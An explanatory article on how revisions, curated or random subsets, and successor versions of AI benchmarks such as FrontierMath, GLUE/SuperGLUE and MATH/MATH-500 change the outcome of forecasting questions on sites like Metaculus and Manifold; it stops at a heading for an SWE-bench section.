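# When the benchmark named in an AI forecasting question is revised, cut down or replaced

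## How a benchmark score decides a forecasting question, and how the benchmark can change

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. The score is usually the percentage of tasks a system gets right. Forecasters like benchmarks because the scores are public and numerical. For example, they can bet on whether any system will reach 85% on a named mathematics test by a given date, which is easier to settle than whether AI will be "good at mathematics" by then. A forecasting question about whether, or when, a score will reach a stated level is called a threshold question.

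The people who maintain benchmarks keep changing them. They correct errors in the answer key, drop broken tasks, or release a harder test once the old one has become too easy. The same AI system then has different scores on the old and new versions, so a question about whether a score will reach a threshold can have two defensible answers if it was written before the change.

FrontierMath is a collection of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, run as a benchmark by the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model receives a problem, reasons and runs code within a limit of one million tokens (word fragments), and submits a short Python function that returns its answer. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing one earns nothing. The percentage score therefore depends on the tasks, the answer key, the code that checks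 answers against the key, and the token limit. Any of these can change, and so can two other things many benchmarks have, a human baseline (the score people get on the same tasks) and an official leaderboard where the maintainers post results.

### From opening to resolution

One example of a threshold question is Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*. Metaculus is a forecasting site where people submit probabilities rather than bet money. Its staff write many of the questions, but any logged-in user can propose one, and moderators select and edit the proposals. Each question has written rules, called resolution criteria, that decide its outcome. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract, and they override any background text that conflicts with them.

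Good criteria can be very exact. Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) concerns Humanity's Last Exam, a broad academic test. It specifies which organisation's figures count, which column of that organisation's online dashboard to read, and what time of day to read it (about 5 p.m. Eastern). The question opened in February 2026, when the top score was 38.3%.

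While a question is open, forecasters can revise their probabilities as often as they like. The resolver, the person or body that applies the resolution criteria, then declares the outcome. Only administrators can do this on Metaculus. The FrontierMath question drew 293 forecasters and resolved No by a wide margin. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives 40.7% as the figure used to resolve a parallel survey question.

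Forecasts are scored when a question resolves. In a worked example from Metaculus, a forecaster who holds 80% throughout a five-day question that resolves Yes gains 70 points on one of the site's two measures, while another who joins late and holds 20% for four of the days loses 68. If the administrators had annulled the question, which means cancelling it without scoring any forecast, neither would have gained or lost points.

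The equivalent on Manifold, a site where people trade with play money, is a resolution of N/A. This returns every trader's stake and takes back the profits of anyone who already sold at a gain, which can leave an account with a negative balance.

Metaculus administrators annulled part of the question *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks before September 2026*, which covered four tests and drew 143 forecasters. The annulled part was about Tier 4, the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Epoch AI had replaced that tier's task set in June 2026. The replacement is the most likely reason for the annulment, though this is inferred from the dates.

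### Four kinds of change

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. A system solves 60 of them, so a question that requires a score of 70% would resolve No. The maintainers then find that 20 of the 40 tasks the system failed are faulty, for example because the answer key is wrong or the task can't be done as written. They remove those 20, which raises the system's score to 75% (60 out of 80). The question would now resolve Yes, even though the system hasn't changed.

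Removing just 15 of the failures would be enough to cross the threshold, since 60 out of 85 is 70.6%. The removed tasks don't all have to be failures. The score rises whenever the system did worse on the removed tasks than on the rest, which is usually true of faulty tasks because a wrong answer key marks right answers as wrong.

The 80 surviving tasks are a curated subset, meaning that they were kept because they passed a quality check. If the maintainers had instead drawn 80 of the 100 tasks at random, perhaps to make the test cheaper to run, the result would be a random subset. The expected score would stay at 60%, with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. The score would reach 70% only if at least 16 of the 20 tasks removed were ones the model had failed, and the probability of that is below one in ten thousand. Two subsets of the same size can therefore affect the same threshold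 question very differently, depending on how the tasks were chosen.

A successor version is a new set of tasks offered as the replacement for an older benchmark. The old test still exists, and the system's 60% score on it is unchanged. On 100 harder tasks, the same system might solve 25, and a 70% threshold that looked a few months away would look remote. A forecaster can't tell from either score what 70% on the old test would correspond to on the new one. Estimating that correspondence is called linking, and it requires systems or tasks that the two tests have in common.

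Maintainers can change a benchmark's tasks, answers or scoring without changing its name. Epoch AI records that it made a large revision of this kind to FrontierMath on 12 June 2026, correcting 135 problems and removing 12 others, 42% of the original 350 in total. Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43. The new data set is labelled "v2", but people still call it FrontierMath, so a question that mentions only "FrontierMath Tier 4" could mean either version.

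| Kind of change | Tasks | Answer key and scoring code | Human baseline | Official leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subset | Fewer, chosen by chance | Same for the tasks kept | Carries over, within sampling error | Usually stays with the full test |
| Curated subset | Fewer, chosen for quality | Usually the same for the tasks kept | Needs measuring again | Often a separate one, which may displace the original |
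| Successor version | New | New | New | New |
| Revision under the same name | Some edited, added or removed | Either may change | May go out of date | Same name, with some or all scores recomputed |

The categories overlap a little. The June update to FrontierMath dropped bad problems, as a curated subset does, and also repaired others. It counts as a revision under the same name because the old label now refers to a different test.

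Smaller revisions can pass almost unnoticed. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* has five entries between 13 November 2025 and 23 January 2026. Two are routine software upgrades. Another raised the models' token budget tenfold, after which Epoch AI reran only a selection of recent, strong models. The January entry deals with two faulty problems in Tier 4. The grader was at fault on one, so Epoch AI regraded answers it already had on file, and five model configurations gained a point, worth about two percentage points on the private set of 48 problems. As in the invented example, but on a smaller scale, the same outputs earned a higher score.

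Corrections can also lower a system's score. The statement of one public FrontierMath problem contained an error, and several models had been giving the right answer to the misstated version.

Humanity's Last Exam got shorter but kept its name. Manifold's *Humanity's Last Exam score in 2025?*, a market from early 2025, described an exam of 3,000 questions. By February 2026, Good Judgment Open described it as having 2,500.

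Revising a benchmark is more likely to change the answer to a question about whether a score will pass a threshold than to one about which system is best. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, an item on the news aggregator Backlist, relays Epoch AI's summary that the June corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. If every system gains several points, the order barely changes, but systems that were just below a threshold now pass it.

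Faulty tasks also limit the highest score a system can get. In the invented benchmark, a system that solved all 80 sound tasks would get 80% on the original test, so a question requiring 85% could not resolve Yes until someone repaired the test. The 85% question on FrontierMath may have had a similar problem. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A system that solved every sound problem and missed every flagged one would have scored around 67%. Forecasters suspected that some problems had errors, but estimated far fewer. The factors listed on the Metaculus question include an error rate of "probably 10%", and a trader commenting on a similar Manifold market cited the same figure and wanted a new market on 85% of the *solvable* problems.

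### Why distant dates are the most exposed

The longer a question stays open, the more likely the maintainers are to revise the test before the question closes. If the chance of a material change were 20% a year (an invented figure), the risk would be 67% for a five-year question and 89% for a ten-year one. The real rate for FrontierMath's Tier 4 looks higher, since its private problem set is dated 1 July 2025 and was replaced less than twelve months later.

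Maintainers have more reason to audit or retire a benchmark as scores approach the high thresholds that people like to ask about. When most failures happen because tasks are too hard, a few errors in the answer key make little difference and attract little attention. As systems improve, faulty tasks account for a growing share of the remaining failures.

Some questions run for decades. Metaculus' *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024) concerns a test of software repairs. It opened in September 2024 with a closing date at the end of 2061, and its 15 forecasters at one point had a central estimate of January 2026. The 37-year window has a drawback. If faulty tasks keep scores below 90%, the question stays open through every later revision, and perhaps after everyone has stopped running the test. A companion question, Metaculus' *When will models hit 97.5% on SWE-Bench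 (Verified Version)* (2024), had a closing date in 2062 and left even less room for faulty tasks. Metaculus annulled it after about six weeks, when it had only one forecaster, so it doesn't show how a revision affects a long-dated question.

Metaculus makes the general point in its own guidance: writing good questions is hard, and it gets harder the further ahead they look.

### What the platforms' rules provide

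Since April 2023, Metaculus has distinguished two ways for a question to fail. It resolves a question as Ambiguous when the facts are unclear, for instance because a data source has disappeared. It annuls a question when the facts are clear but the question is defective, or when events have overturned one of its assumptions. Neither outcome affects anyone's score. Metaculus gives the example of an unstated assumption that a data source's methodology will stay the same, which revising a benchmark would generally violate.

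But under another Metaculus policy, administrators try to replace a source they judge to be defunct, obsolete or inadequate with a "functional equivalent", unless the question rules this out. If a benchmark's maintainers have issued a corrected edition, the administrators could annul the question under the first policy or use the score from the new edition under the second. The general rules do not specify which policy applies, and the competition rules give Metaculus sole discretion over final resolutions.

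On Manifold, a market's creator resolves it and may use personal judgement. Manifold's *Guidance for running a market* makes creators responsible for clarifying the criteria when events make those criteria unworkable. If the criteria are ambiguous, Manifold tells its moderators to press the creator for a decision first. If the creator doesn't decide, three moderators may resolve the market if they unanimously agree on one reading. Otherwise, they declare it N/A.

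Sites where people trade for real money rely more on the written text. Polymarket's *Resolution* says that a market's rules, not its title, define how it resolves. Anyone may propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750, and anyone may dispute it within two hours. After two disputes, holders of a digital token called UMA decide the outcome by vote. Polymarket can add a clarification after trading begins, but it cannot change the question's fundamental intent. In rare cases where neither outcome fits, each side receives 50 cents on the dollar.

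Kalshi, a US exchange, settles its contract on an AI leaderboard using the value that the named source shows at a set time on the expiration date, and ignores later revisions. This rule doesn't help if the benchmark changes a month before the deadline, because the leaderboard would already show the new scores. Under wording from 2022, Kalshi could name a new source or a new underlying measure if something damaged the reliability of the old one.

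Since the general rules leave so much open, some question writers address revision in the question itself. One method is to pin a version, meaning that the question specifies the exact task set and scoring code when it opens. The creator of the 85% market on Manifold came close to this. When asked about the addition of Tier 4, he answered that only the original FrontierMath counted, but he did so in the comments, where a trader could easily miss it.

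The other method is a successor clause, a line in the resolution criteria saying what happens if the benchmark is replaced. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31, 2026* switches to any updated version "with comparable difficulty", which leaves the resolver to decide what is comparable. Manifold's *When in 2026 will OS-World Verified be saturated by AI models?*, on a test of everyday computer use, resolves to N/A if the maintainers substantially modify or discontinue the benchmark. However, only moderators and staff can declare N/A, and Manifold warns creators not to set up markets that rely on them doing so.

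In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) estimate that Metaculus has historically annulled roughly 8% of its questions. They compared this rate with that of 1,499 questions written by their own AI system. An expert forecaster checked 100 of these by hand and found that 3 needed annulling, which gives an estimated annulment rate of about 4% (95% interval 1.1% to 8.4%). In all three cases the data source had failed to supply the figure. A US government shutdown had halted one source, and the other two had never published the required data.

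Neither rate applies well to benchmark questions. The Metaculus figure covers every subject on the site. The generated questions were mostly about policy, markets and diplomacy. They were also all due to resolve within about three months of being written, so their sources had little time to change. For a threshold question that stays open for several years, 8% is probably too low.

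## GLUE and SuperGLUE: a solved language test and its harder replacement

GLUE, a test of English comprehension for AI systems, came out in April 2018. A human baseline was added in May 2019, and a model beat it about two weeks later. By then a harder replacement, SuperGLUE, already existed, and no model passed its human baseline until the end of 2020. A forecasting question about when AI would reach "human level" on a standard language test could therefore have had two answers almost nineteen months apart, depending on the benchmark.

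### Nine tasks and one average

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled GLUE's nine tasks from existing data sets. In the two single-sentence tasks, the system judges whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) and whether a line from a film review is positive (SST-2). In others, it decides whether two sentences (MRPC) or two questions from the website Quora (QQP) mean the same thing, rates how similar two sentences are (STS-B), and decides whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI and RTE) or contains the answer to a question (QNLI). The answers in WNLI, which adapts a set of puzzles known as the Winograd Schema Challenge, depend on what a pronoun refers to.

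Most GLUE tasks use accuracy, but two use correlation coefficients. If a task has two measures, GLUE averages them first, and the headline score then weights every task equally. WNLI has 146 test items and QQP has 391,000, so one WNLI answer counts for roughly as much as 2,700 QQP answers. The best system in the 2018 paper scored 70.0.

Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, measured human performance on the same tasks. They hired online crowdworkers and gave them brief instructions and 20 practice examples per task. Five workers then labelled each of up to 500 test items per task, and the majority answer counted as the human one. The human average was 87.1, compared with 83.9 for the best model as of 24 May 2019.

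Nangia and Bowman call their human baseline conservative, and CoLA suggests how much it depends on who takes the test. The crowdworkers scored 66.4 on CoLA, while linguistics PhD students in an earlier study scored 71.3 on a sample of 200 sentences. Using the PhD students' score in the average would raise the human baseline to 87.6, which is also what Microsoft's MT-DNN model scored when it passed the official baseline on 6 June 2019.

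Microsoft credited the result mainly to a new method for WNLI. Earlier systems had struggled to beat the 65.1 that comes from always giving the more common answer on that task, while MT-DNN scored 89.0. Because WNLI is one of nine tasks, the gain added 2.7 points to the average. Without it, MT-DNN would have scored about 84.9, below the baseline.

Some researchers thought WNLI was broken and avoided it. If GLUE's maintainers had agreed and dropped it, models would have reached human level earlier. On the other eight tasks, the scores Nangia and Bowman report average 85.9 for people and 86.2 for BigBird, their name for the version of MT-DNN that led the leaderboard in May.

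### The re-released QNLI task

GLUE also changed while keeping its name. Wang and colleagues mention in a footnote that an early release of QNLI had a flaw that let systems solve an easier task than the intended one, and that they had since released a corrected version. The footnote doesn't describe the easier task, but it was probably the ranking used in the first paper on MT-DNN, *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding* (2019). QNLI is meant to test separate yes-or-no judgements, each on one question and one sentence. MT-DNN instead ranked the candidate sentences for a question against each other, which raised its accuracy significantly. Picking the better of two candidates is easier than judging each one alone, because one of them is guaranteed to be right.

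*RoBERTa*, a July 2019 paper on a rival model, noted that recent leaderboard entries still used a form of this ranking after the data was re-released. It warned that their QNLI results were not directly comparable with those of BERT, the Google model that most of these systems built on.

The correction raised BERT's scores. Nangia and Bowman report that the larger version of BERT gained 1.6 percentage points on the new QNLI test set and the smaller version gained 0.5. Either gain adds less than 0.2 points to the nine-task average. A system that had exploited the flaw would presumably have lost points.

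The human baseline did not change when QNLI was re-released. Nangia and Bowman had collected their workers' answers before then, so the baseline of 87.1 includes a QNLI score of 91.2 on the old items, while newer models were scored on the corrected test. The mismatch is small, but it can matter in close comparisons. MT-DNN led people by about 0.3 points on the eight tasks other than WNLI, and its QNLI score came from the new items. If the correction helped MT-DNN as much as it helped the larger BERT, most of that lead came from the change of test.

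### Building a harder test

SuperGLUE was in preparation before any model had passed GLUE's human baseline. Its team, which overlapped with GLUE's, issued a public call for tasks and received about 30 proposals (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019, *SuperGLUE*). After discarding those with unsuitable licences or formats, they tested BERT and crowdworkers on the rest. They rejected tasks that people couldn't do without long training, and tasks on which BERT was already close to people or ahead of them. For the second reason, they left out a paraphrase test called PAWS-Wiki, on which BERT scored 91.9% and crowdworkers 84%, and a pronoun test on which BERT scored 91.0 and people 94.9.

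Eight tasks remained. RTE came over from GLUE with its data and format unchanged, and the Winograd puzzles came over in a new format. The other six were new to the suite:

- BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a short passage
- CommitmentBank: how far a writer is committed to the truth of a clause
- COPA: choosing the likelier cause or effect of an event
- MultiRC: questions about a paragraph that can have several right answers
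- ReCoRD: filling in a name missing from a statement about a news article
- WiC: whether a word has the same sense in two sentences

This way of choosing tasks guaranteed a gap between people and the models of 2019. The larger version of BERT scored 80.5 on GLUE, 6.6 points below the human baseline of 87.1. On SuperGLUE it scored 69.0, 20.8 points below a higher human baseline of 89.8. GLUE had included tasks such as QQP, on which BERT easily beat the crowdworkers, and SuperGLUE excluded such tasks.

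SuperGLUE also built its human baseline differently. It took the human scores for RTE, WiC, MultiRC and ReCoRD from earlier papers. For the other four tasks, it used Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who had done at least as well as the median worker in a training round, whereas Nangia and Bowman had required only 65% correct. Five workers labelled each of 100 test items per task (all 146 for the Winograd puzzles), and the majority answer counted.

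The two tasks common to both suites show how this affected the numbers. RTE has a human score of 93.6 in both, because the SuperGLUE team reused Nangia and Bowman's figure. On the Winograd puzzles, the human score rose from 95.9 to 100. GLUE workers judged whether a rewritten sentence followed from the original, while SuperGLUE workers judged directly whether the pronoun referred to a marked noun. The same researchers supplied the test items for both, drawing on fiction books, so the format and the choice of workers probably account for most of the difference.

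*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues that human baselines of this kind are unreliable and questions whether it is fair to call systems that exceed them superhuman. Small samples are one reason for doubt. The human score of 89.0% on BoolQ is based on 100 items, so its standard error is about 3 points. Even if the other seven human scores were exact, the eight-task average would have a standard error of about 0.4 points.

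### When models passed the second baseline

Progress was again fast. The SuperGLUE team's best BERT system scored 71.5. T5, an 11-billion-parameter Google model from late 2019, scored 89.3, against a human baseline of 89.8. In December 2020 a Microsoft model passed the human baseline with 89.9, according to *DeBERTa* (2020), the paper that describes the model. Endicott, in *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test*, reports that a Google system, T5 + Meena, reached 90.2 on 5 January 2021. A combination of several DeBERTa models reached 90.3 a day later.

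Barnett (2020) had asked Metaculus forecasters about this threshold in August 2020, in *When will a language model meet or exceed the human baseline*. The question closed on 1 November with 37 forecasters and a median forecast of 11 March 2021. It resolved as 30 December 2020, ten weeks before the median but just inside the middle half of the forecasts, which ran from 26 December 2020 to 28 June 2021.

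The title of Barnett's question refers to "the human baseline" without giving a number. This caused no trouble, because the baseline stayed at 89.8 throughout. Testing people again while the question was open could have moved the threshold, and DeBERTa's margin over it was a quarter of the standard error that BoolQ alone contributes to the baseline. A baseline of 90.0 would have delayed the outcome by a week, until T5 + Meena's result. A baseline of 90.5, less than two such standard errors above the published one, would have delayed it by more than five months.

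That last figure follows from a second question, in Forecasting AI Progress, a 2020–21 Metaculus tournament with prize money. Instead of a date, Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art performance on SuperGLUE be* (2020) asked for the top score as of 14 June 2021, and it resolved at 90.4. The median forecast among the 71 forecasters was 90.46, and the middle half of forecasts ran from 90.3 to 90.79.

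The forecast was accurate but easy, because forecasting stayed open until 13 February 2021, more than five weeks after the top score had reached 90.3, and a top score rarely falls unless the maintainers rescore or remove an entry. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, later published an analysis of whether the tournament's forecasts were systematically too optimistic or too pessimistic about AI progress. The SuperGLUE question is little evidence either way, since the test had almost stopped registering progress. Samuel Bowman, who worked on both suites, said in January 2021 in VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance* that SuperGLUE had only a small margin left in which to detect improvement, and no successor was planned for the near term.

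### The same claim under two criteria

If someone had asked in early May 2019 when an AI system would reach human level on a standard test of English comprehension, either GLUE or SuperGLUE would have been a reasonable way to settle the question.

| | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the average | 9 | 8 |
| Human baseline | 87.1 | 89.8 |
| People tested | Crowdworkers, recruited the same way for all tasks | New crowdworkers for four tasks, earlier papers' figures for four |
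| Larger BERT model | 80.5 | 69.0 |
| First system above the baseline | MT-DNN, 87.6 | DeBERTa, 89.9 |
| Date | 6 June 2019 | 30 December 2020 (as resolved on Metaculus) |

The dates are 573 days apart. A yes-or-no version with a deadline at the end of 2019 would have resolved Yes on GLUE and No on SuperGLUE.

A successor clause would not obviously have helped. Nangia and Bowman's paper was already describing SuperGLUE as GLUE's follow-up in May 2019, before MT-DNN's result in June. A clause that switched to the successor as soon as one was announced would have moved the question to the new test a few weeks before the old threshold fell, and kept it open until the end of 2020. If the clause took effect only once GLUE's maintainers had retired the test, the question would have resolved in June 2019. (A forecaster would face a similar choice years later with ARC-AGI-2, the replacement for a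 test of visual puzzles.)

"Human level" changes with the test, just as the meaning of a raw score like 87% does, because each human baseline is itself a test score that depends on the items and the people who took it. BERT's distance from the human baseline tripled between the two papers, although BERT hadn't got worse. The human scores also can't be used to convert results from one suite to the other, since different people took each suite and linking them would require much more than a single pair of averages.

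GLUE's crowdworkers saw 20 practice examples per task, while BERT trained on all the available data, including 364,000 examples for QQP. When Nangia and Bowman limited BERT to 500 examples per task, its GLUE average dropped from 80.5 to 68.5, and its gap to the human average grew from 6.6 points to 18.6. Most of the apparent closeness to human level in May 2019 therefore depended on training the model on far more examples than the people had seen.

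One Metaculus question, *How many parameters (in billions) is needed to achieve superhuman few-shot performance* (2020), did include a restriction of this sort. It concerned how large a model would have to be to beat people on SuperGLUE after seeing only a handful of examples, which is closer to how the crowdworkers took the test. DeBERTa's result didn't settle the question because it relied on task-specific training. The 32 forecasters had a median of 107 billion parameters, with a middle half from about 25 billion to 627 billion. The question closed to forecasts at the end of 2021, but it is scheduled to resolve on 31 December 2029, nine years after the first model passed SuperGLUE's human baseline.

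## MATH and MATH-500: when a random sample stands in for the whole test

Unlike SuperGLUE, which was designed to be harder than GLUE, MATH-500 is a random tenth of the test problems in MATH, a test of competition mathematics. Many researchers have reported scores on MATH-500 since 2023. A system's scores on MATH and MATH-500 should usually be within two or three points of each other. The main exception is a system trained on the other nine tenths of the test problems, as one of OpenAI's was when the company created the subset.

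### The original test

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems span seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. A system puts its final answer in a marked box, and a program compares it with the answer key, treating equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 1/2 as the same.

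The first models scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40% if the trend in model size continued, far more than was practical. A Google model passed 50% about fifteen months later.

They also gave 20 of the test problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. Scores ranged from 8 out of 20, for a student who disliked mathematics, to 18 out of 20, for a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Forecasters later used the medallist's 90% as the standard for expert performance. With only 20 problems, that figure has a standard error of nearly 7 points.

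### How 5,000 problems became 500

For the 2023 paper *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to check mathematical solutions one step at a time, using solutions in which people had labelled each step as right or wrong. If all the labelled solutions had come from the 7,500 MATH training problems, the model might have overfitted to those problems.

According to systems-analysis.ru's *MATH 500*, the researchers therefore moved 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems into the training pool and tested on the remaining 500. They picked the 500 uniformly at random, unlike the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which had to pass a quality check. They then compared the sample's mix of subjects and difficulty levels with that of the full test and judged it broadly representative.

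Other groups then adopted the 500 problems. *MATH-500*, an entry on the aggregator site awesomepapers.io, lists 53 papers that use the subset, including the one on Kimi k1.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The switch seems to have spread by convention. Cost was probably one reason, since newer models write long solutions. Vals AI, which tests models, recorded one model writing more than 26,000 characters on one problem.

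As MATH-500 came into wider use, it became harder to tell which set of problems a name referred to. *Beyond the First Error* (2025), a paper on another step-by-step checker, reports results on "MATH500" but cites the 2021 MATH paper for it. It also describes training on "the MATH training set", which could now mean either 7,500 or 12,000 problems. Vals AI, in its archived results for MATH-500, calls it "the MATH benchmark".

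Another subset in use, Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5*, contains only the 1,324 test problems at the highest difficulty level, so it is far from a random sample. A system that solves 80% of these and 98% of the easier problems would score about 93% on the full test, and probably within a couple of points of that on MATH-500. A question with a 90% threshold would then resolve Yes on the full test but No on Level 5.

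### How far a sample of 500 can be off

A system's score on 500 random problems depends partly on which problems come up. The standard error gives the typical size of this chance effect:

√( p(1 − p)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1) )

Here p is the system's score on the full test, n is the number of problems in the subset and N is the number in the full test. The first part is the usual formula for the error in a random sample. The second part reduces that error because the subset contains a tenth of the test, and the error would fall to zero if the subset contained every problem.

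For a full-test score of 90%, the formula gives √(0.9 × 0.1/500 × 0.9), or about 1.3 percentage points. The system would score between 87.5% and 92.5% on about 95% of the subsets OpenAI could have drawn.

Now suppose a question asks whether a system will score at least 90%, and the resolver uses MATH-500:

| Score on all 5,000 problems | Standard error on 500 (points) | Chance of at least 90% on the 500 |
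|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1.5 | Under 0.1% |
| 88% | 1.4 | 8% |
| 89% | 1.3 | 25% |
| 90% | 1.3 | 54% |
| 91% | 1.2 | 82% |
| 92% | 1.2 | 96% |
| 95% | 0.9 | Over 99.9% |

The choice of version can easily change the outcome for a system within a point or so of the threshold, but almost never for one five points away. For a question about a date, the effect also depends on how fast the best score is rising. At 15 points a year, an error of 1.3 points moves the date by about a month.

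OpenAI drew the 500 problems only once, so every system answers the same ones. If they happen to be slightly easier than the full test, most systems will score too high, and testing more systems won't average the error away. Running one system on all 5,000 problems would show how much the sample raised or lowered its score, provided it hadn't trained on any of them.

Sampling error shrinks as scores approach 100%. Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* lists OpenAI's GPT-5 at 99.4% and o3 at 99.2%. That is a difference of one answer in 500, and the standard error is about 0.3 points.

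### What happened to the forecasts

Jacob Steinhardt, one of MATH's creators, commissioned forecasts in August 2021 through Hypermind, a site that pays forecasters for accuracy. Forecasters competed for a $5,000 prize pool by predicting the best MATH score by any system as of 30 June in each of the next four years.

| Date | Central forecast | Best accepted score | Problems behind the score |
|---|---|---|---|
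| 30 June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Full test |
| 30 June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% | The 500 |
| 30 June 2024 | 31% | At least 69.6% | – |
| 30 June 2025 | 52% | At least 94.8% | – |

The last two outcomes are lower bounds, since a best-ever score can't fall. The 94.8% comes from a separate Metaculus question that resolved in January 2025, and using it here assumes that the two questions had similar rules.

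The forecasts were much too low. The 2022 result came from Google's Minerva model and appeared on the day the question resolved, according to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). Until then, the best score had been about 7%. Steinhardt had also paid a forecasting group called Samotsvety about $2,500 for a separate forecast of MATH scores in 2026, and the 2022 result was already at around the 75th percentile of that forecast. MATH-500 didn't exist yet, so there was no doubt about which version of the test the question meant.

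In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) resolved a June 2023 forecast about MATH using the 69.6% score from *Let's Verify Step by Step*. That paper tested on only 500 problems, a tenth of the MATH test. The standard error at that score is about 2 points, which is very small compared with the gap between 69.6% and the forecast of 21%.

Using a sample matters more for Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, which also resolved at 69.6%. The median forecast was 76.3%, and the middle half of forecasts ran from 70.7% to 79.5%. The result was only 1.1 percentage points below that range, so the same system could quite possibly have scored within it on the full test.

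A rule about training data mattered more. The 69.6% came from taking the most common answer among many attempts at each problem. When the step-by-step checker chose the answer, the system solved 78%. Steinhardt's rules barred training on the test set, and he disqualified the higher score because the checker's training data violated them. He was presumably referring to the 4,500 problems that OpenAI had moved from the 2021 test set to its training set. The decision lowered the outcome by about 8 points, four times the standard error.

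Tools made an even bigger difference. In August 2023 a paper reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could run code, and a reader asked Steinhardt whether that result would count. A commenter who had helped collect MATH's human scores replied that the questions assumed no calculator, because a short script can solve many competition problems by trying every possibility. For one Metaculus question, the no-calculator rule had appeared only in a comment from early 2022.

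Barnett's (2021) question, *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025*, asked for the best score on "the MATH dataset". It resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025, when its 76 forecasters were predicting 95%. That score probably came from OpenAI's o1 model, which reached about 95% in September 2024. If so, OpenAI may well have measured it on its own 500-problem subset. A score of 94.8% is exactly 474 out of 500, but this is weak evidence because half of all scores with one decimal place correspond to a whole number of problems out of 500.

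The version of the test made little difference to Barnett's question because it asked for a number. It could have changed the answer to a yes-or-no question with a threshold of 95%. The system would have missed that threshold by one answer on the 500 problems, but its score on the full test could plausibly have been anywhere from 93% to 96.6%.

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 specialists and experienced forecasters also made predictions about MATH for 2024 and 2030. The AI specialists' median for 2024 was 80%. In the first round, the superforecasters (generalists with strong track records) put their 95th percentile at only 55%, and they raised their forecasts considerably after Minerva. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that specialists had given the 2024 outcome a 21.4% probability and superforecasters 9.3%. The institute's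 summary gives neither the winning score nor the version of MATH, so it's unclear whether a different sample of problems would have changed these figures.

### When a system has trained on the other 4,500

Training on the other 4,500 problems raises a full-test score, whereas sampling error is as likely to lower a score as to raise it. Suppose a system solves 80% of problems it has never seen and 95% of those it trained on. It would score 80% on MATH-500 but 93.5% on the full test (0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 80). The 13.5-point gap is about eight times the standard error, and a question with a 90% threshold would resolve Yes on the full test and No on the subset.

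OpenAI released its step labels as PRM800K, so other developers can train on the 4,500 problems too. *Beyond the First Error* compares several checkers, including one trained on PRM800K, and rightly tests that one on the 500. The checker's score on the full test would be hard to interpret because the full test includes the 4,500. Its score on Epoch AI's Level 5 set would be hard to interpret too, because about nine in ten of those problems should be among the 4,500.

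Requiring "the full MATH test" therefore doesn't always make a question stricter. The full test gives a more precise score for a system trained only on the original 7,500 problems, but only the 500 can give a fair score for one trained on the larger pool, which includes the other 4,500 test problems. A question writer who wants the full test would also need to bar training on any of its 5,000 problems, and the resolver would have to rely on developers to disclose what they trained on.

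Even the 500 problems in MATH-500 may have been in models' training data, since they have been public since 2021. Vals AI raised this possibility. If a model was trained on the whole test, its scores on both versions are too high by about the same amount. This makes both scores poor measures of mathematical ability, but it doesn't create a gap between them.

### The 2025 takedown

MATH's main public copy disappeared the day after Barnett's question resolved. On 2 January 2025, Art of Problem Solving (2025), a company that teaches competition mathematics, asked the hosting site Hugging Face to remove the data. A script had found that more than 10,000 of the 12,500 problems closely matched ones in Alcumus, the company's practice system. Some of these problems came from outside competitions, which had given the company permission to use them. The company's staff had written the rest and all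 the solutions.

Hugging Face disabled access to the MATH files. Its *Dataset Card for Mathematics Aptitude Test of Heuristics (MATH) dataset* still describes the problems, beneath a notice of the copyright complaint. However, the data was easy to find elsewhere. On 10 January 2025, a contributor to a GitHub thread told users to switch to a copy kept by EleutherAI, a research group, and to filter it if they wanted only the Level 5 problems.

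MATH-500 also stayed up on Hugging Face, with solutions, after the takedown. Each problem keeps its file name from the original test, so anyone with a copy of the full data can tell which 500 problems OpenAI held out and score a system on both versions.

The takedown changed no problems or answers, so a score from a surviving copy means the same as one from the original. But it could make a question that names the Hugging Face page as its source harder to resolve. The tournament's 2030 question and the last of Steinhardt's four dates were still open. On Metaculus, administrators could reasonably treat EleutherAI's copy as the "functional equivalent" that the site's policy allows. The case for accepting MATH-500 would be weaker if the system had trained on the other 4,500 problems, since its scores on MATH-500 and the full test could then differ widely.

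## SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified: a curated subset that took over the name

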